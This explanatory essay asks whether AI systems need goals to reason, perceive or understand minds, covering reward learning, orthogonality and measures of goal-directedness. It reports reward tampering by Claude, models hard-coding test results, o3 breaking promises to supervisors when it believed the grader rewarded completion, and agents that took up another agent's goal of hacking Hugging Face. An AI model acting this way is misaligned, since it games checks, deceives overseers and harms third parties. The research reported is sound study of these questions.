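# Do AI systems need goals to reason, perceive and understand other minds?

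## What the question asks

A chess engine examines its possible moves, scores the positions that would follow, and plays the move with the best score for its own side. A weather model takes measurements of the air and sea and calculates how conditions will change over the coming days. Both programs work out what will follow from a given situation, but only the engine ranks the outcomes and picks its output to bring about the ones that rank highest. The weather model uses the same calculation whether it predicts a storm or a dry week, and does nothing to favour either.

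Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about how much a mind could do if it worked like the weather model. Some hold that only a creature that wants something can perceive, reason or understand other people, and that a machine without wants could at best imitate these activities. Others hold that wanting is separate from intelligence, and that engineers could leave it out even though evolution combined the two in animals. The engineer Eric Drexler takes the second view in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He thinks people misjudge what intelligence requires because every intelligence they have met so far came from biological evolution.

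Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people use "goal" for at least five different things.

### Five things called a goal

A single large language model can illustrate all five. Such a model is a neural network (a program built of many simple connected units) that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict text, then reward it for correct answers to problems. Later, a user asks it to book a flight.

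The first stage is pretraining. A training program feeds the model passages of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every word or word-fragment that might come next. Suppose a passage reads "the flight from Lisbon lands at noon", and after "lands at" the model gives "noon" a probability of 2%. The training program computes a number called the loss, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the word that came next. It then adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections, so that "noon" would have received a slightly higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. The loss is a *training objective*, the quantity that a learning procedure adjusts a system to improve.

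Reinforcement learning comes next and brings a different training objective. The model writes several responses to a problem, a checking program gives each one a reward (1 for a correct answer, say, and 0 for a wrong one), and the training program makes the rewarded responses more likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies training with random rewards, sets out the standard formula for the direction in which the weights should move:

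$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* a response, *θ* the weights, *π* the probability the model gives that response, and *r* the reward. *J* is the average reward, which training is meant to increase. The symbol ∇ (the gradient) gives the direction of change in the weights that most increases whatever follows it, and 𝔼 means an average over many problems and responses. In this simplest version, a response with a reward of 0 has no effect on the weights because the term becomes zero, while a reward of 1 shifts the weights towards producing that response again. The reward is a multiplier in the training program's arithmetic and need not appear in the text the model reads. The procedure runs the same way if the rewards are replaced with random numbers, so nothing in the update rule itself concerns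 correctness.

If a trained model aims at anything, that aim is a *learned goal*, meaning one that the model itself represents or acts on, whether or not its designers intended it. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI, defines a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve, and distinguishes explicit from implicit goal-directedness. An explicitly goal-directed agent represents the state it is trying to achieve, compares it with the present and plans how to reach it. An implicitly goal-directed agent has only habits of response that reliably bring about the same state. A learned goal could be explicit or implicit.

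Learned goals can differ from training objectives because training data often fit more than one goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same behaviours are optimal for both throughout training. A system trained in such an environment may keep its skills but pursue the unintended objective once conditions change. In the usual example, trainers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin that lay to the right, and the agent learned to run to the right. Similarly, rewarding the language model for answers that a checker accepts might teach it to get things right or to satisfy whatever is doing the checking, and nobody could tell which from the practice problems. The difference would show on the airline's website if the payment failed and the model had to choose between reporting the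 failure and producing something that looked like a confirmation.

The request to book the flight is a *supplied goal*, a task that someone outside the system gives it for one occasion. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding software that lets it browse, keep notes and fill in forms, and users then often state the goal in ordinary language. The system may pursue the goal very persistently, but it has that goal only from the time of the request until the ticket is bought.

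Hunger, by contrast, returns every day without anyone's instruction, whatever else the animal is doing. A standing internal motive like this is a *drive*. The flight-booking system would have one if it looked for more flights next week unasked, or resisted being switched off between bookings. Drexler thinks that current systems by default show what he calls responsive agency, meaning that they apply intelligence to a task when someone prompts them or gives them a role. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry blames much confusion on the use of one word for both the context-invariant drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. These do differ, but his distinction leaves out learned goals. He writes that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, but the video-game agent learned to run right without anyone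 programming it to.

Finally, there are goals that an observer merely *attributes*. A traveller who watches the system retry the payment page nine times may say that it is determined to get the seat. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of a driver who complains that the car did not want to start. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that attributing goals helps people explain and predict what agents do, but warns that behaviour alone is an unreliable basis for doing so. With animals, observers can at least interpret behaviour in terms of feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that there is no such list for language models, so an observer has to guess at their beliefs and goals together. *Anthropomorphism in the age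 of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. Researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness to replace guesswork, but none of them turns a casual remark about what a system wants into evidence that it has a goal.

### Being trained on an objective and wanting it

People easily assume that a system's training objective is also its learned goal, because "reward" sounds like something a learner would be glad to get. Textbooks encourage this assumption by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. The philosopher de Font Reaulx describes a puzzle about reward, which theorists expect to be both a simple signal that updates the learner and the thing the learner is trying to achieve.

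In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued that an agent trained with reward need not come to want reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it drops litter in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the drop, such as those for recognising litter, gripping it and carrying it to the bin. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no reason to seize it, because training has only strengthened computations about litter, not thoughts about the button. Turner called an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward, and he saw no reason to expect the robot to become one.

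Two objections to Turner's view have some force. The first is that mathematical theorems guarantee, under certain conditions, that a reinforcement learner ends up with the policy that collects the most reward. Turner replies that these conditions fail outside small problems, because they require the learner to try out the available actions, and a real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. The second objection is that training selects for high reward and so must select for agents that seek it. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that aim at it above all. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in the room, training favours seeking red things as much as it favours seeking reward.

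These replies show that the inference is invalid, but its conclusion could still be true. A plain update rule can still produce a network that plans, and such a network might plan for reward. Turner's original case also assumed a learner that knows nothing about reward when training starts, whereas a language model has read about reward, graders and AI during pretraining. In a later essay, Turner concedes this oversight and now thinks reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers nudged the model Claude towards tampering with its own reward function, and it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He treats the cheating that developers often see, such as writing the expected test results straight into a program, as a separate behaviour in which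 the model finds an unintended way to do well on the task. He also concedes that motives are hard to test, because different motives can produce identical behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describe a way to distinguish some of those motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For an early snapshot, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40%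 of the time, compared with 24% for the copy trained to believe that it rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the rates were 87% and 9%.

So more reinforcement learning had made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about what earns reward. That is a learned goal in at least the weak sense, and it is closer to the training objective than Turner's robot would suggest. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding settings they tested, and their measure does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. The broken promise also does not meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, since the model finished the task. A system's training objective is some evidence of what goals it has learned, if any, but experiments are needed to identify them.

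### Three senses of "necessary"

The claim that a system needs a goal to reason can mean that reasoning involves a goal by definition. If someone defines reasoning as choosing means to an end, then it requires an end, and no experiment could show otherwise. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, ties intelligence to goals in roughly this way. Drexler finds such definitions too narrow, arguing that writing an insightful reply to a question surely counts as intelligent. Any argument about a claim of this kind should be over whether the definition fits the ability people had in mind.

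A system might instead need a goal to *acquire* a capacity, or to *exercise* it once acquired. People, too, can need a motive for one and not the other. For example, a child may learn to read out of fear of the teacher and then read for sixty years without that fear.

Whether the statement "a language model needs a goal to do arithmetic" is true depends on what "goal" and "needs" mean. If "goal" means a training objective, the statement is true of acquisition for every model that developers now build, because without a loss or a reward the training program would have no direction in which to move the weights, and they would stay at their random starting values. It is false of exercise, because the model can still add after the developers fix the weights and shut down the training program. If "goal" means a supplied goal, the statement is nearly true of exercise, but only in the limited sense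 that something has to determine which numbers the model adds. If "goal" means a drive, such as curiosity or hunger, the facts about training don't settle whether the statement is true. Someone who thinks a machine must have a drive before it can add needs separate evidence, and has to specify whether the machine needs the drive while it learns or for as long as it calculates.

Many arguments in this area confuse needing goals to acquire a capacity with needing goals to use it. A system shaped by reward may not have to keep seeking reward to work. Goals may also have helped a model learn to answer questions, even if the finished model answers them without any reward. The same confusion arises with evolution. Drexler writes that every cognitive capacity in animals exists because it supported survival and reproduction. He is describing how animals acquired their capacities, and an animal that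 lost its appetites might or might not still see and remember perfectly well.

### Hume and Bostrom

The idea that reasoning and wanting are separable is much older than computers. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He held that reason discovers relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or between causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, but the arithmetic doesn't give him the wish to pay it. That impulse comes from some desire or aversion, and reason can only direct it. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

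Hume's argument concerns action and the will. It does not show that a mind without passions could not think, though people sometimes read it that way, and it does not make the merchant's total depend on his debt. But Hume adds that causes and effects could never concern us if we were indifferent to both, so a wholly indifferent merchant would not start on his accounts. The user's request prompts the language model to reason, as the debt prompts the merchant, so the passion may belong to the user while the model does the reasoning. Hume also warned that calm desires, which cause little disturbance, are easily mistaken for reason, so a system's even tone is poor evidence that it has no motives.

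The best-known modern form of the separation is the *orthogonality thesis* of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A superintelligent machine could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom says Hume's theory would support the thesis, because it denies that a sufficiently intelligent agent must acquire beliefs that motivate it by themselves, but he does not think the thesis depends on Hume.

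Bostrom pictures intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent, so every agent has a position on both. Even when he imagines a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, he supposes that its builders could give it a final goal. The weather model has no place on this graph, and the thesis leaves open whether a vastly more capable system of the same kind is possible. Drexler borrows Bostrom's vocabulary when he calls intelligence and goals orthogonal dimensions, but he also concludes that a system can be highly intelligent with no autonomous goals at all. That further conclusion needs separate support, and Drexler tries to support it by arguing that developers select systems for performance on tasks and not for survival. He accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of human writing and commercial pressure could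 each still produce systems that pursue goals.

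## How to tell whether a system has goals

Whether the weather model has any goals depends on what counts as evidence of a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, which give different results even for simple machines. Six cases show how the tests differ: a falling stone, a thermostat, a chess engine, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word, and a medical image classifier designed to count one kind of error double.

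### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people may credit a system with goals when doing so helps them predict what it will do, even if they have not found a goal inside it. In what he called the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what such an agent would do, given its beliefs and desires. In the *physical stance*, the observer predicts from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up.

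*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) works through three of Dennett's examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The intentional stance is clearly better for a game-playing network. A mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would mostly be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. That network can play well without searching ahead, so on this view a system can have a goal without planning.

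Orseau and his co-authors turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer records what a system takes in and what it does, then asks how probable that behaviour would be if the system were a *device*, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, or an *agent*, which usually picks the best action for some goal. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

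Here *M_g* is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and *M_d* is the probability averaged over all device rules. The experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of four goals, one per balloon. A device's rule determined each move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The calculation favoured the device description for some paths and the agent description for others. A triangle that occasionally switched balloons could still count as an agent.

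The answer depends on the observer as well as the system. In the most general version, a description's weight halves with each extra bit of length. An observer with unlimited computing power could rewrite any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits to the description, which limits how decisive the result can be. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

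The mathematician Lionel Levine thinks the intentional stance increasingly suits AI agents, though not calculators or compilers. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site. Another AI agent had given them that goal, so an observer could not have predicted their behaviour from what any human operator wanted.

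### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues also start from Dennett, but they measure how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's decisions. Suppose a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer with no theory about the mouse gives each direction a probability of 50%. An observer who thinks the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes fails to get it can give the cheese side 80%. The standard score for such forecasts is the average logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what the mouse did. The observer without a theory scores −0.69 and the other −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

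The general formula is:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^*(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

*U* is the goal under test, written as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. *π* is the system's actual behaviour, *D* is one of its decisions, *Pa_D* is what it can observe when making that decision, and |*D*| is the number of options. *π\** is an imaginary agent that pursues *U*. For each level of success, the calculation uses the imaginary agent that reaches that level and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. It then keeps the agent that best predicts the real system. This randomness is called entropy, hence the name "maximum entropy goal-directedness". Maximising it keeps the observer from assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

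A system that chooses at random scores zero, as does any system measured against something its decisions cannot affect. The weather model therefore has no goal-directedness towards the weather, however accurate it is, as long as nobody changes the weather in response to its forecasts. Likewise, the next-word predictor has no goal-directedness towards the printed page it predicts. It would score well if an analyst made its own accuracy the target, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic system looks maximally directed towards its own outputs when there are enough utility functions to choose from. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

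Their experiments used a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal square while wind pushed it towards a cliff. As the researchers made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell for perfectly successful agents when the goal region grew from one square to four, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. A low score doesn't show that a system lacks goals, since the system may have a goal that nobody thought to measure.

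A high score can mislead too. Levine imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns up the cooling, which makes the room colder still. The basic maximum-entropy score would be as high as before, because it treats reliably avoiding an outcome the same as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest multiplying the score by −1 when a system does worse than chance, but the rewiring raises a deeper doubt about whether the thermostat ever had the goal of keeping the room warm.

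*Discovering Agents* (2023), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to slow the water in a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone also fails the test, but a thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently had they known it would control an air conditioner instead of a heater. Kenton and colleagues also count the whole process of reinforcement learning as an agent, since most systems trained this way would change their behaviour only if someone retrained them.

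### Preference as a broken symmetry

LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines goal-directedness in terms of preference rather than prediction. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call an agent goal-directed if it "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. For example, a chess engine breaks the symmetry between winning and losing by treating one of them as better. The definition matters to LawZero because it hopes to build a highly intelligent predictor without goals.

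The most useful example from Fornasiere and colleagues is a pair of classifiers. Suppose that one in three tumour scans with a certain appearance shows a malignant tumour. Developers train a plain classifier by log likelihood, so the penalty for each scan is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the classifier gave the correct label. Every scan counts equally, and the average penalty is lowest when the classifier gives these scans a one-third probability of malignancy. If the developers count malignant scans double, the penalty is lowest at a probability of one half. With this weighting, a true probability *p* becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The double weighting reflects a decision that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, and it distorts the reported probability. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that the plain classifier has no goal and the double-weighted one does. A language model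 trained only to match the distribution of human text also has no goal relative to that text, though developers can easily give it one through reinforcement learning or the software around it.

The definition depends on the phrase "relative to that text". A hospital could leave the penalty unchanged and put every malignant scan into the training set twice. The arithmetic and the ideal classifier would be the same, but the classifier would now be neutral relative to its training data. So the definition compares a system's outputs with a reference that somebody has to choose, and it doesn't identify anything inside the network as the goal. The double-weighted classifier also has a preference only in a very limited sense, since it overstates the chance of cancer but does nothing to cause cancer.

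Applying the definitions to all six cases gives these results:

| Case | Does a goal help to predict it? | Maximum-entropy score | Does it break a symmetry? | Would it adapt if its actions had new effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | Zero, if it has only one possible path | No | No |
| Thermostat | Borderline | High towards the set temperature | Yes, it favours one temperature | Not without its designers |
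| Chess engine | Yes | High towards winning | Yes | Only if it searches using the current rules |
| Theorem prover | Yes, if its search is too long to trace | High towards settling the statement | Not if it seeks proof and disproof equally | Only if it works from whatever rules it receives |
| Next-word predictor | Little | Zero towards the text it predicts | Not relative to its training text | No |
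| Double-weighted classifier | Little | Zero towards what the scan shows | Yes | No |

The theorem prover matters most for the question of whether reasoning needs goals. A prover that searches equally hard for a proof and a disproof of a statement favours neither result, yet it takes steps that lead towards an answer, and an observer can predict those steps by supposing that it is trying to find one. This prover has a goal if preferring an answer to no answer counts as one, but not if a goal has to favour one state of the outside world over another.

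### Whether intelligence implies goals

Some writers have used mathematics to argue that highly intelligent systems must have goals. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One condition rules out cycles. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to swap C for B, B for A and A for C, ending up with what it started with and less money. In *coherence arguments*, writers use results like this to claim that any agent that violates the conditions will lose things it values. They reason that a highly intelligent machine would avoid such losses, so it must maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals.

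Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts the mathematics but rejects the final inference. His argument runs as follows:

1. A machine far more intelligent than people would make no exploitable errors that people could notice, so to them it would look like a maximiser of expected utility.
2. Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a system's complete policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history of the world. Give a value of 1 to each action that the policy would choose and 0 to every other action. The system then achieves the highest possible total.
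3. Some behaviour is not aimed at anything in the ordinary sense. A robot that constantly twitches is one example, and a program that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A" is another.
4. Therefore, knowing that a machine looks like a maximiser of expected utility doesn't tell anyone that it has goals.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but never influences its movements. He agrees that nobody would build this robot, but that is a fact about what people choose to build, and he is only denying that goals follow from intelligence alone. He also expects that a machine that explicitly represented and maximised a utility function would usually be goal-directed.

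The utility function in Shah's second step only restates the behaviour and predicts nothing new, but that doesn't rescue the coherence argument. Researchers who want a useful measure of goals have to exclude or discount such functions. MacDermott and colleagues don't count a system's own actions among the things it might be aiming at, while Orseau and colleagues give longer descriptions less weight. With restrictions like these, "this system has a goal" becomes a substantial claim that could be false, and coherence alone can't establish it.

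Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks Shah's argument misses how coherence works in practice. One of her two objections in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) is that Shah argues about what coherence logically implies, when the important question is how likely different kinds of behaviour are. Coherence could make goal-directed behaviour much more common without making other behaviour impossible.

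Her other objection is that coherence is a relation between behaviour and the preferences inside a system, so an observer can't judge it from behaviour alone. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. An outsider could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. But if the program prefers its user to have both a good membership and more money, it has spent an extra dollar and got less for it. The program then has a reason to change, if it can notice and correct the problem. Its designers also have a reason to change it, and in a competitive market a less wasteful program might replace it.

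Grace thinks such corrections would probably make the program more goal-directed, because a system that stops working against itself moves the world more forcefully in one direction. For example, a system that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some exact sequence of twitches. She calls these hypotheses plausible but doesn't claim to have proved them. She adds that the pressure towards coherence can't be overwhelming, since humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years.

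Grace's argument works best for systems that already want something. She concedes that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise limits the pressure toward goal-directedness to systems that start with at least a little of it. Coherence might therefore turn weak goals into strong ones, but it doesn't explain how a pure predictor would acquire its first goal. Grace also suggests that a system's makers may reshape it if it frustrates their own preferences, but that pressure comes from what the makers want rather than from the system's intelligence.

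### Measurements on language models

Shah later helped to measure how goal-directed language models are. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define the property as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". This separates trying from ability. A weak model that does its best can be fully goal-directed, while a stronger model that cuts corners is not. Their score is:

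$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Towers built from randomly chosen blocks would average 15 cm, and the model can measure blocks well enough to reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a text-based world of three, four or five blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so repeated measurements gave a better estimate. One task was to build the tallest two-block tower, and another was to divide blocks of known height into two towers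 as nearly equal as possible. A harder version of the second task also required the models to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the chosen one and a 20% chance that an excerpt from Wikipedia would interrupt the work. The last task combined this harder version with unknown heights. The researchers also tested each ability alone, such as estimating one block's height, and ran 10,000 simulations to estimate how well a model would do if it used those abilities fully. They ran every model 30 times on each task and subtask for each number of blocks.

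Most models were not fully goal-directed. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several readings, then built a poor tower without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. GPT-4o was excellent at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it had to choose the arrangement first. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its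 abilities allowed.

Long conversations can make language models less accurate, so the researchers checked whether this explained the shortfall. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation, and the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves. But developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that skips measurements might be following a learned goal at the expense of the one in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge this, and they measured only how well models pursued the prompt's goal. A thermostat could get a perfect score on this measure because it has no abilities to leave unused. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the environment's replies. The experiments show that a model can have an ability and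 leave it partly unused, so ability and the pursuit of a goal are separable in practice. They don't show whether the ability could exist without any goal.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests in which researchers intervene on a system, rather than only watch its behaviour, to find out whether it stores and maintains information about a goal or merely appears to. Levine points out that any purely behavioural test faces a mathematical obstacle, because without further assumptions the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of beliefs and goals. For example, a drone that delivers a pizza to a motorway could have a bad map or an unusual goal. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by controlling one of the two, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3's beliefs about its grader.

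## The claim that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals

Some of the best-known definitions of intelligence in AI make goals necessary. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". By this definition, the weather model is not intelligent, however accurate its forecasts are.

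McCarthy did not think he had a solid definition of intelligence. He wrote that nobody could yet say in general which kinds of computation people want to call intelligent. He regarded intelligence as a set of mechanisms, only some of which computers had. His list of the branches of AI includes planning, which starts from a goal, but also pattern recognition and drawing inferences from facts, which he describes without mentioning goals.

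### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed a similar idea mathematically in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward between 0 and 1. They chose reward because an examiner can't explain a task in words to a dog or an unfamiliar machine, but can reward it for doing the right thing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. Always guessing one head wins half the time if the coins are fair. A more intelligent player would keep track of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

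An agent's score is its performance over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent expects in that environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

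IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it does well in one complicated environment and fails in almost all the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well does better. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

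Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Neither reason applies to a predictor whose forecasts are published. Meteorologists can compare a weather model's forecasts with the actual weather, and ships change course because of those forecasts.

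A defender of the formula could reply that a forecast is an action, like a guess in the coin game, and that accuracy is its reward. The weather model would then have a goal, but only because an examiner had attached a reward to its output. The formula scores a system by the reward it collects and places no limits on how the system works inside. A program that always guesses "one head" does as well as possible with fair coins, though it learns nothing and ignores its rewards. It would do badly elsewhere, since two environments can look alike and reward opposite guesses. To score well across many environments, a system has to use the reward signal to work out what the examiner is rewarding. So the definition requires a system to respond to the goals it is given, but not to have a drive or any goal that lasts beyond the test.

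*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) reviews five definitions of general AI and concludes that they treat intelligence as something a system shows by acting. Researchers who want to build agents have good reason to define intelligence this way, but the definition doesn't establish what a predictor is unable to do. Even if we call only systems with goals "intelligent", we still have to find out whether a system without goals could prove theorems or work out what a stranger believes.

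### Sutton's argument

Sutton accepts McCarthy's definition and says that a system without goals is merely a "behaving system". He also has an argument that people who reject the definition need to answer. He gave it in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and it can be put together from several answers in Patel's interview, *Richard Sutton*:

1. Knowledge requires a standard that can show it to be right or wrong.
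2. Only a goal supplies such a standard. In reinforcement learning, for example, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward.
3. Predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is not a goal, because the predictor has no influence on the tokens it predicts.
4. A large language model therefore has no goal, and without one there is no right thing for it to say and nothing that could count as its knowledge.

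It is hard to deny that knowledge needs some standard of correctness, but Sutton also wants the system to notice when it falls short of that standard and learn from its mistakes during normal operation. He says that a language model is never surprised in any meaningful sense, because an unexpected reply from a user does not change the model. Patel answers that models often notice partway through a math problem that their approach is wrong and try another, but Sutton wants a more lasting change. Yet a person with severe amnesia, who can form no new memories, still knows what they learned before the illness. Similarly, a system that has trouble acquiring knowledge because it cannot update can still keep what it already knows.

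The premise that only a goal supplies a standard is weaker, and Sutton gives a counterexample. In the same answer he says that a system modelling the world has ground truth, because it predicts what will happen and then sees what happens. Later he describes one of the four parts of an agent as a transition model, which predicts what each action would lead to and is "not learned from reward". It has to predict reward along with everything else, but it learns from all of the agent's sensations.

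So we judge predictions and actions by different standards. Someone who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia is right regardless of what anyone wants, but whether they should give only the name or add a history of the city depends on what the answer is for.

Sutton denies that language models meet even the standard for predictions, because they learn to predict what a person would say and not what will happen. The difference matters when most writers repeat a myth, because a model trained only to match their writing gets a lower loss by repeating it too. But what people write also depends on what happened. A model will predict the next number in a table of tides better if it has learned how tides work, and the printed number shows how far off its prediction was. Text therefore does provide a check on beliefs about the world, though indirectly and imperfectly.

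Sutton has a stronger case when he says that predicting text is not a goal, and the maximum-entropy score of MacDermott and colleagues supports him. Even Patel concedes that next-token prediction is not a goal about the external world. But next-token prediction is only the first stage of a language model's training. Patel notes that a model with further training had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agrees that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it to them, but replies that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

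An earlier essay by Sutton makes it even harder to say that language models lack goals. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, the essay adopts Dennett's test for goals, which a language model working through a long proof often passes.

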